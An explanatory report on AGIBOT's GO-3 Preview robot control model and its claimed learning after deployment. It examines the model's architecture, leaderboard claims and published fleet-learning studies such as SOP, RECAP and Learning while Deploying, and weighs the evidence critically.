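# How AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview learns from robot mistakes after deployment

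## What GO-3 Preview is and what AGIBOT announced

GO-3 Preview is a robot control model that the Shanghai company AGIBOT released on 29 October 2026. Like many such models, it turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in everyday language into movements. AGIBOT says it keeps improving after delivery because robots at work record their own attempts, including failures, and the company's software uses those records to improve later attempts. In the best-known example, AGIBOT reports that task success at a Shanghai convenience store rose from 28.6% to 85.7% over five days.

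AGIBOT ships more humanoid robots than any other company. It shipped roughly 9,700 of the 22,000 or so shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint cited in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). Few of those 22,000 robots do ordinary work. More than 60% went to performances, education and data collection, about 19% to guided tours and greeting shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. A company that wants to sell robots for manufacturing, logistics or shops has to show that they can cope with places that haven't been set up for them.

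### Why a robot that works in the laboratory fails in a shop

Suppose a robot has learned to take a bag of crisps off a hook. People recorded its training examples, probably in a laboratory or data-collection hall, under the same lamps and with the same few bags. In the shop, the rack stands beside a bright refrigerator, the bags have Christmas packaging, and the hooks are closer together. A human assistant would hardly notice, but the robot's network now receives images unlike any in its training data, and nothing guarantees that it will respond with a sensible movement. 网易's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026), a launch-day report from the AI outlet Xinzhiyuan carried by the portal NetEase, gives unfamiliar light, backgrounds and packaging as examples of this problem.

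Shops add further difficulties. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AGIBOT's embodied intelligence research centre, called the convenience store "real enough, and hard enough" and, according to Gasgoo, noted that tasks interfere with one another in a small space. A robot restocking a shelf may block the place where customers collect orders, delaying several deliveries. Small errors also add up within a single job. A robot that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole job only about 77% of the time.

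A robot ordinarily doesn't adapt after delivery because its neural network stops changing. The onboard computer runs the network but does not train it. To fix a persistent fault, engineers typically go to the site, steer the robot by hand through the job many times, retrain the network elsewhere and install the result. When AGIBOT announced SOP, an earlier fleet-training system, it complained that conventional methods of this kind depend on data collected offline. Support is also expensive. According to *具身下半场怎么打* (齐, 2026), Qi Chengyong's report on the October launch for the technology outlet Leifeng, AGIBOT partner Wang Chuang said the company had started with one support engineer for every robot, had reached one for every ten and was aiming for one for every thirty.

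Xinzhiyuan's reporter complained that most robots are at their cleverest on the day they leave the factory. The reporter also acknowledged that other developers had already got real robots to learn after deployment, though with people still stepping in. So AGIBOT did not invent the idea, and how much human help its version still requires needs checking.

### The terms

A *policy* is the trained network that turns camera images, robot state and an instruction into movements. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. When a robot with fixed weights encounters the Christmas crisps, it reacts on the second day as it would have on the first.

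*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a technical paper on AGIBOT's method for pooling the experience of many robots, writes the policy as π_θ(A_t | o_t, g). The observation o_t is what the robot perceives at moment t (the camera views of the rack and its own joint positions), g is the instruction ("take the crisps off the hook"), A_t is a short sequence of upcoming movements, and θ stands for the policy's weights. Retraining changes θ, while o_t comes from the shop and g from the person giving the order.

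Most current policies of this kind are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which developers build on a model that can already process images and text. This helps in a shop because the system can interpret "the green bag behind the red one" before anyone has taught it to move an arm. GO-1, AGIBOT's first model in the series, is a VLA. The download page for its weights, AgiBot-World's *GO-1*, lists InternVL 2.5-2B, a small open vision-language model, as its foundation.

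A *trajectory* is a recording of what the robot saw and did during one attempt at a task, and how the attempt ended. For the crisps, it would hold a few seconds of video from each camera, the arm's movements over the same seconds, and a mark of 1 if the bag ended up in the basket or 0 if it ended up on the floor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* defines the aim of training as maximising the expected value of that mark, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Any published success rate is an estimate of this probability, and ten attempts give a much rougher estimate than a thousand.

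On 1 September 2026, AGIBOT (2026) released 11,430 robot trajectories from 14 industrial and household tasks. The robot acted on its own in 2,393 of these, succeeding in 1,024 and failing in 1,369. The rest, about four fifths, appear to be expert demonstrations and recordings in which a person stepped in to correct the robot.

Developers use trajectories in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the policy further to copy example trajectories for a task. For example, a person guides the arm to the hook two hundred times, and the policy learns to reproduce those motions. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A robot might find that lifting the bag before pulling it works better than pulling straight, even if no demonstrator lifted it first. The two methods can overlap. The robots in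 *Learning from Fleet Experience* make their own attempts, but the policy then copies selected stretches of the successful ones, so the update is supervised.

A *world model* predicts what the robot will see after a given action. Given a picture of the rack and a planned tug to the left, it would produce a picture of the expected result, perhaps with the neighbouring bag swinging off its hook. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026), a survey of where the field is heading, treats world models and VLAs as separate lines of research that have recently begun to merge. Developers can use a world model to let a robot practise in a simulated shop, where its mistakes don't break anything. In April 2026, AGIBOT presented its Genie Envisioner 2.0 as an interactive simulator of this kind.

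Prediction can also be built into the policy itself. A conventional VLA may produce a reasonable next movement without estimating its consequences, so a hand reaching for a cup knocks over whatever is next to it. *部署态加速，智元要打通物理AI全链路* (2026), an article on the launch by the business outlet 36Kr, gives this example and describes GO-3 Preview as predicting before it acts. AGIBOT calls the architecture that does this the World Reasoning Action Model (WRAM).

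*Zero-shot* means testing a robot on a task it had no training examples of. Robotics announcements often don't distinguish this from testing a familiar task with a changed appearance. For example, asking the crisps robot to hang up umbrellas would be a zero-shot test if its training included no umbrella tasks, but asking it to pick up crisps in a new wrapper would not, because it has already practised picking up crisps.

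### What came out, and when

On 27 October 2026, AGIBOT announced Genie Master, an agent program that supervises the robot by planning long tasks and handling failures. AGIBOT released it before the model that moves the robot. According to *智元发布具身Agent框架Genie Master* (2026), a short news item from IT Home (IT之家), AGIBOT said that G2 robots running Genie Master in a real convenience store had found the causes of their own failures and adjusted, without human demonstrations or a human in the loop. The company called this the first validation in a real business of "Physical RSI" (recursive self-improvement), its umbrella term for robots that get better through their own work.

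GO-3 Preview followed on 29 October at AGIBOT's Innovation Day, a presentation of more than two hours at the Shanghai World Expo Center. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder who runs the company's embodied AI business, introduced it and said it ranked first on three robotics leaderboards. 齐 describes an industry worried that general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would soon make specialised robot models pointless. Yao replied that general models take too long and cost too much per decision for factory work that demands speed and precision.

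At 10 a.m. on 2 November, six G2 robots began a 24-hour shift in a store in Shanghai's Xuhui district. AGIBOT streamed the shift live until the following morning. English-language coverage followed within days, including a Gasgoo article on 6 November.

Three product names recur in all of this, and press reports do not always keep them apart.

| Product | What it is | Its share of the work |
|---|---|---|
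| GO-3 Preview | The policy | Turns images, robot state and an instruction into movements |
| Genie Evolver | The post-training system, which combines real robots, physics simulation and a world model | Improves the policy's weights through practice |
| Genie Master | Agent software that sits above the policy | Plans long tasks, checks results and deals with failures during the shift |

In the crisps example, Genie Master determines that the rack needs filling and later detects that a bag has fallen. GO-3 Preview moves the arm. The policy runs practice attempts and is updated in Genie Evolver. A shop robot's success rate can rise while its policy stays the same, if the software above it has learned to give better instructions or to try again.

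### What GO-1 and GO-2 had already promised

AGIBOT had made a similar promise when it launched GO-1 in March 2025, listing "Continuous Self-Evolution" among the model's abilities, alongside learning from videos of people. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), the technical report on GO-1, describes a collection of more than a million trajectories across 217 tasks and reports that policies trained on it did 30% better on average than policies trained on an earlier public collection. The results published at the time are good evidence for the value of gathering a large body of data in advance, but they don't show whether a robot can improve at a customer's site.

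AGIBOT unveiled GO-2 on 9 April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026). Its main new feature was an "action chain-of-thought", which links the model's reasoning about a task to the movements that carry it out. AGIBOT also said in *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* that training in real environments after release turned GO-2 from a static model into one that keeps evolving. With GO-3 Preview, AGIBOT made this promise for the third time in under twenty months and added a before-and-after measurement from a working shop.

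### The promised open release

Yao said on 29 October that AGIBOT would open-source both GO-3 Preview and Genie Master by the end of 2026 (路, 2026, *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源*). A 20 November DoNews column, *智元想做具身智能的“安卓”，但安卓的赚钱逻辑不在系统里*, still described the release as a plan. As of early December, neither GO-3 Preview's weights nor a technical report on the model or on WRAM appears to be public.

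AGIBOT has kept a promise of this kind before, with GO-1. The research group OpenDriveLab's project page dates the model's technical report to 10 March 2025 and its open release to 19 September. The release included a script that outsiders could use to fine-tune the model. In OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1*, the developers report that a version trained on a single type of robot learned to fold cloth on other types from fewer than 200 demonstrations. But the licence for the GO-1 weights forbids commercial use, and the launch reports on GO-3 Preview don't specify its licence.

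A DoNews columnist argues that the plan mainly serves AGIBOT's own interests. The columnist says AGIBOT lacks data from varied workplaces and would gain it if other companies built on GO-3 and sent back their records. The columnist adds that AGIBOT wants to set the industry's standards and needs a new story for investors after a funding round in October pushed its stock-market listing into 2027. The argument about data seems the strongest, because a model that learns from deployment becomes more valuable to its owner as more deployments supply it with data. It is unclear whether customers will agree to send AGIBOT recordings of their premises.

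An open release would let outsiders check some of the claims. They could run the policy on their own robots and repeat the benchmark tests. They could not repeat the convenience-store result from the final weights alone, because they would need the weights from before and after the five days, the trajectories from the shop and a log of every attempt.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything public about GO-3 Preview comes from AGIBOT, through launch talks, company announcements, executive interviews, and press reports that repeat them, so five articles that give the same number are still reporting one measurement. The reports also do not always agree. 齐 reports from the launch that robots in the store raised their success rate from 20% to more than 80% after something blocked a hook. These figures may be rounded versions of the 28.6% and 85.7%, or they may come from a different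 task. IT之家 applied the phrase "first validation" of Physical RSI to store work that AGIBOT had announced by 27 October, while Gasgoo applied it to the livestream that began six days later.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* is far more precise than any of the press reports. It gives the algorithm, the number of trials and the rules for counting a success. However, its experiments used π0, an existing open model from another developer, as the policy instead of GO-3 Preview, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded and put the objects back afterwards. The paper is therefore good evidence about a learning method that AGIBOT says it built into GO-3 Preview, but only indirect evidence about the product.

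## How the model is built and tested before it meets a real shop

AGIBOT trains GO-3 Preview in two stages before a customer receives a robot. Pre-training gives the policy general skills, mostly from video, and post-training in Genie Evolver improves particular skills through practice. The company cites two experiments on scale and first places in three simulated benchmarks as evidence of how good the model is before deployment.

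### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a tray, and its camera image shows a counter with the cup, a kettle and a pile of lids. 网易's *刚刚，机器人学习进入「全链路Scaling」时代* (2026), a second launch-day article, describes what WRAM does with such an image.

A visual encoder called CoAE processes the camera image first. Much of the image, such as the print on a cup or the reflections on a kettle, is useless for moving an arm. CoAE reduces the image to a set of numbers that preserve what matters for control, including the cup's position, shape and distance from the kettle. AGIBOT designed the encoder to keep enough detail while running fast enough for a moving robot.

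The next component is SVP, the single-step visual planner, which uses the encoded image and the instruction to predict how the scene will look at several future moments. For the cup, these might be the gripper beside it, the gripper closed around it, and the cup above the tray. SVP makes all the predictions in one forward pass, meaning the data run through the network once. Many video generators instead start from random noise and clean it up over many passes. If a generator needed twenty passes of 50 milliseconds each, the robot would wait a second for its plan, and a customer might move the cup in that time. The robot model in *RynnUnify* (2026) takes a similar shortcut, doing a single step of the clean-up and deriving its movements from the video generator's internal signals.

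An inverse-dynamics model then turns the predicted change into movements. It takes the predicted views together with the robot's own state, and outputs the arm movements that should get from the present to the predicted future. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, calls this design "plan-then-act". In mathematical terms, the design splits one probability into two:

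p(o′, A | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) × p(A | o, o′)

As before, o is the observation, g is the instruction and A is the movements. The new symbol, o′, stands for the future views. SVP handles the first factor, and the inverse-dynamics model handles the second. The second factor doesn't include the instruction because the movements that carry a cup from counter to tray are the same whether the customer ordered tea or coffee.

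A drawback of this split is that the inverse-dynamics model may act on a wrong prediction. If SVP predicts the cup in the gripper but gets the kettle's position wrong, the inverse-dynamics model may produce a smooth, accurate movement that hits the kettle.

### The cup from the left or the right

Each recording shows one way of doing a task, although several would usually work. Suppose the gripper reaches the cup from the left in half of the recordings and from the right in the other half. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the midpoint, an approach from straight ahead that nobody demonstrated.

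A model that can generate either route avoids the midpoint, but during training its prediction may not match the recording. SVP may predict a good approach from the right when the recorded movements are for an approach from the left. Training on that pair would teach the inverse-dynamics model to respond to a picture of one approach with the movements of the other.

AGIBOT's remedy is KASO, or knowledge-aligned selective optimisation. The system generates several candidate futures from the same starting image, perhaps three that approach from the left and two from the right. It estimates how compatible each candidate is with the recorded movement and uses the better matches to train prediction and action together. When the recording shows an approach from the left, the system excludes the right-hand candidates from that example. It would keep them if the recording showed an approach from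 the right, so the model can learn both routes without mixing them up.

KASO is a sensible answer to a known problem. But without a technical report, outsiders can't check how it measures compatibility or how much it improves the model.

### What videos of people leave out

About 90% of GO-3 Preview's pre-training data is recorded from the viewpoint of a person doing a task. A robot can use this data because the first factor in the two-factor split contains no robot movements. A video of someone putting a cup on a tray is therefore a complete training example for that factor, with the early frames as o and the later frames as o′. According to 网易's article, this kind of data also covers more places and skills than robot demonstrations do.

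*OpenWAM*, a project hosted at Stanford, is a separate example of the approach. Its developers pre-trained a video model on about 14,640 hours of robot and human recordings, without action labels or readings from the robots' joints, and trained the inverse-dynamics model separately. In their transfer experiments, they adapted only the video predictor to each new task and reused the inverse-dynamics model unchanged.

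Human video cannot supply the second factor. It doesn't contain motor commands or show how hard the fingers pressed, and a person's arm and hand positions don't translate directly into a robot's joint angles or gripper path. Robot trajectories provide this information because they pair camera images with joint movements. At the launch, AGIBOT also presented AGIBOT WORLD 2026, which Xinzhiyuan describes as a real-robot dataset on the scale of a million items. This dataset presumably makes up part of the remaining tenth.

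The same gap affects learning after deployment. A shop's security camera could record thousands of hours of staff filling shelves, and that footage might improve the robot's predictions. But only the robot's own attempts would show which of its movements made the bag of crisps fall.

### Two experiments on scale

Shanghai Observer's *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (2026) summarises two experiments that Ren Guanghui presented at the launch. In the first, AGIBOT increased the amount of training data, and average zero-shot success over 100 tasks in 20 skills rose from 13.4% to 56.4%. In the second, it enlarged the model, and zero-shot success rose from 56.2% to 73.2%. The news report concludes that physical intelligence is starting to follow a verifiable scaling law, a regular relation between the resources put into a model and its performance.

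The report gives no data size or model size for either experiment, which makes the results hard to interpret. If AGIBOT used ten times as much data, that tenfold increase brought 43 percentage points. If it used a thousand times as much, each tenfold increase brought about 14 points on average, and the next one could be very expensive. Two endpoints also can't establish a law, because any number of curves could fit them. AGIBOT may have measured sizes in between, but the report doesn't include them.

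AGIBOT disclosed more about the data for its earlier models. The GO-1 technical report described its million trajectories in detail, and for GO-2 AGIBOT gave a rough figure of "tens of thousands of hours" of interaction data. For GO-3 Preview, the clearest number is the 90% share of human data, which isn't enough to work out the total.

According to 网易's article, AGIBOT calls a task "zero-shot" if the model received no supervised fine-tuning on real-robot data for it. The model may still have seen examples, because the pre-training data could include videos of people doing the same task. The rise to 73.2% is therefore weaker evidence that the model can do unfamiliar tasks than that a larger model gets more out of its pre-training.

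For harder tasks, AGIBOT fine-tunes the model on a few demonstrations. After such fine-tuning, GO-3 Preview picked up, aligned and inserted Lego bricks in one demo, while agent software set the order of the steps.

Even at its best zero-shot success rate, the robot fails more than one attempt in four. If each step failed that often, it would finish only about 21% of five-step jobs, so a shop could not use it without further training.

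### The three leaderboards

AGIBOT says GO-3 Preview ranks first on RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum. 路 dates all three first places to the week of the launch. Shanghai Observer names the leaderboards but gives no scores, and no score for GO-3 Preview could be found elsewhere. How much the rankings mean therefore depends on the quality of the tests and the strength of the competing models.

RoboDojo is the best documented of the three. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes 42 tasks for two simulated robot arms at a table. The tasks fall into five categories: generalisation, memory, precision, long jobs and "open" tasks, whose specific goals do not appear in the training data. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. The organisers supply 100 demonstrations for each of the other 34 tasks and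 none for the eight open ones. Each policy attempts every task 50 times, usually with three separately trained versions. Its overall result is the average of the five category averages.

In July 2026, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 8.80% of attempts by this measure. Human experts steering the same simulated arms succeeded in 76.03%, so the tasks were feasible. AGIBOT's GO-1 succeeded in 0.53%. The organisers also changed the lighting, backgrounds, objects and clutter in some scenes, much as a move from laboratory to shop would, and nearly every policy did far worse. GO-1's score on those tasks, which includes credit for partial progress, fell from 3.16 to 0.01. If GO-3 Preview really led this table in October, it was a large improvement on GO-1.

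A non-profit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the RoboDojo leaderboard and excludes companies from the official evaluation. The organisers also test models on hidden scenes to catch developers who tune a model to the published ones. Under the July rules, an entry can be verified only if its developers release the tested weights and code. GO-3 Preview is still unreleased, so its result would count as unverified unless the organisers have changed those rules.

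RoboTwin tests two-armed robots under random changes to the scene. Chen and colleagues consider their own benchmark, RoboDojo, harder in this respect because it puts up to 25 distracting objects on the table, while RoboTwin 2.0 uses at most ten. Shanghai Observer doesn't specify the version of RoboTwin on which GO-3 Preview led.

RoboColiseum appears to be AGIBOT's own benchmark. Yao Maoqing, who announced the three first places, is a corresponding author of the paper that presents it, *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Several of its tests use AGIBOT's G2 robot. A competitor's press release, *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026), lists 78 tasks in four categories, and *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) gives the same number and categories for a benchmark in AGIBOT's toolchain. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a first place there carries less weight than one on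 a leaderboard run by outsiders.

RoboColiseum's scoring also differs from RoboDojo's success rate. For a typical policy test, RoboColiseum awards up to 100 points for intermediate steps and another 25 for finishing everything within a limit on the number of commands, then divides the total by 125. A robot that earns half the points for intermediate steps in every attempt but never finishes a job would score 40 out of 100, while its success rate would be zero.

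Yin and colleagues compared the simulator with real robots across 22 combinations of robot and task. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97, so tasks that went well in simulation generally went well in reality. This is good support for using the simulator to find weak spots. However, the comparison covered a limited set of tasks, and a high correlation doesn't mean the two scores are equal.

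The paper, published in November, lists 12 selected policies from RoboColiseum's first season and all 11 systems on the second-season leaderboard. GO-3 Preview is in neither list. It may still have led the first season, since the paper includes only some of that season's entries. Prime-0 has the highest overall score of the 12, at 77.54 out of 100.

Rankings on this leaderboard also change quickly. HiDream announced on 8 September that its model was first for robustness with 0.692, or 69.2 out of 100. In the November paper, it scores 79.78, behind Prime-0 at 86.53.

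### A rival with no robot training

On 1 November, three days after AGIBOT's launch, the Chinese company 星衍智能 claimed that its own system, Auriga, led RoboDojo. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) presents the company's account. Auriga is a harness, which is software that lets a general model operate a robot. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Auriga turns camera images into measurements, so Astra can look up a cup's position and size instead of estimating them from a picture. Astra then specifies where the fingers should touch, how fast the arms should move and in what order. The harness shows the planned path before the arms move, and stops them if they stray too far from it. Astra receives the new measurements and plans again from there. Auriga also keeps a searchable record of each attempt and its result.

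The company reports a success rate of 57.74% over 6,300 episodes. On memory tasks, Auriga reached 92.99%, above the 74.33% that the human experts scored in July. But the test rules differed from those for an ordinary policy.

| | Ordinary policy on RoboDojo, July rules | Auriga's reported run |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the test tasks | 100 for each of 34 tasks, none for the other eight | None |
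| What produces the movements | A trained policy, working from images | GPT-6 Astra, with tools for measuring and planning |
| Number of episodes | Usually 6,300 (42 tasks, 50 attempts, three trained versions) | 6,300 (42 tasks, three random seeds) |
| Preparation for particular tasks | Training on the supplied demonstrations | No task-specific scripts, one fixed harness throughout |

Practice on the test tasks can make a large difference. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model trained on just two of the RoboDojo tasks. It succeeded in 21 of 540 episodes across the whole benchmark, and 15 of those successes came from the two tasks it had trained on. Auriga had no such practice, which makes its score more impressive. The launch reports for GO-3 Preview don't state whether AGIBOT used the supplied demonstrations.

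But an agent may also get extra time to reason, which a policy has no use for. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which also tests agents on RoboDojo, the researchers paused the simulation while the agent reasoned. If Auriga's makers did the same, their score leaves out the seconds or minutes during which a real conveyor would have kept moving. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a test of four general models on RoboColiseum, found that high costs and long waits still limit the models' practical use. These findings support Yao's argument that factories need specialised models, though they concern speed and price more than skill.

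Both claims to first place may have been true when the companies made them. Auriga may have overtaken GO-3 Preview, or the companies may have been looking at different groups of entries. Xinzhiyuan wrote that GO-3 Preview beat GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, but that could refer to a separate Astra entry from RoboDojo's own researchers. Without GO-3 Preview's score, nobody can compare it with 57.74% to settle the matter.

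Neither claim concerns learning after deployment. Auriga can pick up a toy it has dropped and carry on, and its makers have their own scheme for grading self-improvement, but they kept the harness fixed for all 42 tasks. AGIBOT's first places likewise measure a model's performance at one moment, and a model could lead all three leaderboards while still repeating the same mistake in a shop. To measure learning after deployment, a developer would have to test a robot, let it work, and test it again under the same conditions, preferably alongside a second robot that received no updates.

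## Published studies of robot fleets that learn while working

AGIBOT researchers ran two studies with before-and-after tests of this kind before GO-3 Preview came out. They published SOP (Scalable Online Post-training) in January 2026 and Learning while Deploying at the end of April. In both studies, a group of robots practised for a few hours while a central computer retrained their shared policy. The starting policy was a version of π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, so neither study tested GO-3 Preview. But both papers include the learning rule, the robot hours and the scoring, which AGIBOT has not disclosed for the convenience store.

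### How one robot's attempt reaches the others

Suppose a robot drops a carton while filling an open cooler. In the system that *SOP* (2026) describes, software on the robot stores the camera images and movements until the attempt ends, then uploads the whole recording to cloud storage. A central program, the learner, adds it to a pool of recent attempts from every robot. The learner repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights using a batch of recordings drawn from both this pool and a fixed collection of older demonstrations. It publishes the new weights after every 25 training steps.

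Each robot loads the update between attempts, because changing the policy during an attempt would mix the behaviour of two policies in one recording. Robots and learner otherwise run independently, so a slow upload from one robot doesn't hold up the others. The researchers kept the update to about 780 megabytes by freezing the language part of the model and training only the parts that process images and produce movements.

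Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, timed a later version of this loop with 16 robots over eight hours. The fleet made 1,604 attempts, about 12 per robot per hour. Recordings became available to the learner a median of 41 seconds after an attempt ended, and updates took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. A dropped carton could therefore influence another robot's policy within minutes, although a single recording among many would change it very little.

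### Learning from a correction

The SOP loop works with different learning rules. Its best results came with HG-DAgger, a 2019 method in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. If the gripper drifts towards the wrong edge of the carton, the operator steers it back and completes the grasp. The recorded demonstration then starts from the robot's own mistake. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such mistakes, because an expert's gripper seldom drifts that far.

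The learner updates the policy by this rule:

θ ← arg min_θ E_(s,A)∼ξ [ L(π_θ; s, A) ]

Here s is the robot's observation and instruction, A is the recorded movement, and ξ is the batch. The loss L measures how poorly the policy reproduces A in situation s, so minimising its average is supervised fine-tuning. SOP changes the supply of examples, which now come from the current policy's attempts and arrive while the robots are still working.

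Training only on fresh examples could make a policy forget older skills. SOP therefore gives every task an equal share of the batch, then divides each share between new and old recordings:

ω_on = exp(α · l_on) / (exp(α · l_on) + exp(l_off))

ω_on is the share of new recordings, while l_on and l_off are the recent average losses on new and old ones. The factor α is greater than 1, which favours new data. If both losses were 0.5 and α were 1.5, for example, 56% of the task's examples would be new. Once the loss on new recordings had fallen to 0.1, the share would drop to 41%. The system always keeps it between 20% and 80%.

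### Ten robots, three hours

The main SOP experiment used ten AGIBOT G1 robots, a two-armed model that preceded the G2 in the convenience store. Four practised restocking groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. All ten shared one policy, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on about 160 hours of data from these tasks.

After three hours of practice with corrections, the policy succeeded in 94% of 200 grocery trials, 96% of 50 laundry trials and 98% of 50 box trials. The box result, 49 successes in 50 trials, is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to above 99%. AGIBOT reported a 33% improvement in the grocery tasks over the policy before practice, which implies a starting success rate of 61% if the gain is in percentage points or about 71% if it is relative.

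The grocery trials used 40 products, all among the more than 500 used in the policy's earlier training. About 70% of the 40 typically appeared again during the practice session. To succeed, a robot had to choose the right item from a cluttered set and place it within a time limit. The result is good evidence that robots can get better at handling a shop's existing stock, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle new products.

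The researchers then varied the number of robots restocking groceries.

| Robots | Success after three hours | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 minutes |

Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one at reaching 80%. *SOP* describes this speed-up as approximately linear, which is generous, since a linear speed-up would have been fourfold. The four robots also used more robot time in total, 287 minutes against 174 for the single robot. This could still be worthwhile for a company that has idle robots and a customer who wants results quickly.

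In another comparison, the researchers started with a policy trained on half the available data. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The two durations are not directly comparable, because several robots can practise at once. If all four robots of the smaller set-up took part, three hours meant up to 12 robot-hours. SOP was still much more efficient than the extra demonstrations. Earlier training still mattered, because policies that had more of it also finished with higher success rates.

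A web summary of AGIBOT's *SOP* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the convenience store. The company says it moved robots to places absent from their earlier training, where their performance could drop, and that a few hours of practice improved it significantly. AGIBOT has not published the number of trials or the performance figures from before and after the practice, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company also says that robots trained with SOP worked for more than 36 hours without human intervention, but on tasks they had practised.

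### What a failed run adds

A demonstration records what an expert does in the situations an expert gets into. As Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains, a robot trained only on demonstrations will make a small error, end up in a slightly unfamiliar situation and then be more likely to make a larger error. A failed run records this whole sequence, including what the scene looked like when the robot could still have recovered.

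Copying a failed run would teach the policy to fail again, so training has to identify which movement caused the failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot using an espresso machine. The robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle and later can't fit it into the machine. Because the mistake was in the grasp, discouraging only the last few movements would make the robot worse at inserting the portafilter without improving how it grasps it.

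The usual remedy for this problem is a *value function*, a network that estimates from the current situation how well the attempt is likely to go. If the estimate falls just after the robot lifts the portafilter, the learning algorithm can attribute the drop to the grasp. Wang and colleagues plotted such estimates for two attempts at making tea. The most probable value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 in the successful attempt, while in the failed one it rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 and stayed there. Two attempts can only illustrate how a recording with a single mark at the end can yield information about every second before it.

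The value function learns these estimates by comparing failures with successes. If a robot knocked over the teapot in every attempt, its recordings would show movements to avoid but none to prefer. Someone would have to demonstrate a better movement, or the robot would have to find one by chance.

In September, AGIBOT released 11,430 trajectories with this mixture as the reinforcement-learning part of its AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset. The tasks include plugging in an Ethernet cable and unlocking a door with a key. The robot succeeded in 43% of the runs it made on its own, but AGIBOT doesn't explain how it selected the runs, so this figure isn't a measure of how good its robots are.

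The annotations may be more useful than the totals. They divide the recordings into 98,159 subtask segments, each labeled by whether the robot completed the subtask. In a run that ends with the door still locked, for example, the robot may have grasped and inserted the key correctly. These labels identify such successes directly, while a learner given only one label per run would have to infer them statistically. Annotators also marked 26,493 disturbances, 5,795 stretches in an error state and 10,684 human interventions. Interventions outnumber error states by almost two to one, perhaps because operators often stepped in before anything had visibly gone wrong. In its announcement, AGIBOT describes possible research uses for the data but reports no policy trained on it.

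### Labelling good and bad movements

Physical Intelligence published a method for using such mixed experience in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call it RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Its value function V estimates the number of steps left before success, as a negative number, and gives failed attempts very low values. RECAP then calculates the *advantage* of a movement, meaning how much better things went than expected:

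advantage = (r_t + … + r_(t+N−1)) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

The robot loses one point per step, so r is normally −1. Suppose the value function estimates that a robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt. Ten steps later, the estimate is 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the original estimate. If it crumples the shirt instead and the estimate rises to 150, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60.

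RECAP turns this number into a text label. Movements above a threshold get "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an additional input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label. This lets the policy learn from failed runs without being taught to repeat their mistakes.

Human corrections always receive the positive label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always make good corrections, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In each round of training, the robots collect a batch of attempts, and engineers retrain the policy from its original pre-trained version before the robots try again.

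In one test, the robots folded T-shirts and shorts without any corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts, they completed 50% more garments per hour, with success above 90% from the first round. For box assembly in a factory setting, each round consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human intervention. Output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success within a ten-minute limit.

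A narrower experiment gives the clearest example of practice removing a particular fault. The researchers laid a shirt on the table in a position that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. A shop with a recurring error would want something close to this, but it might not be able to make 1,200 attempts with the same product.

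### How Learning while Deploying uses its failures

AGIBOT's researchers had tried RECAP inside the SOP loop, where it did worse than human corrections, especially with groceries. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning accurate values for such a wide range of objects. Learning while Deploying, three months later, aimed to improve the value estimates and use them more directly.

The new system keeps two additional networks on the central computer. The first, a critic Q(s, A), scores a one-second stretch of movement A in situation s. The second, V(s), estimates the spread of those scores across all the movements on record for that situation. An attempt earns a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. To score earlier movements, the critic trains towards this target:

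y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ(V(s′))

Here r is the reward earned during the stretch and s′ is the situation at its end. H is the length of the stretch, 30 control steps. The discount γ is 0.9999, so success counts for slightly less the further away it is. Quant_τ picks a score from the spread in V, and τ sets how optimistic that score is.

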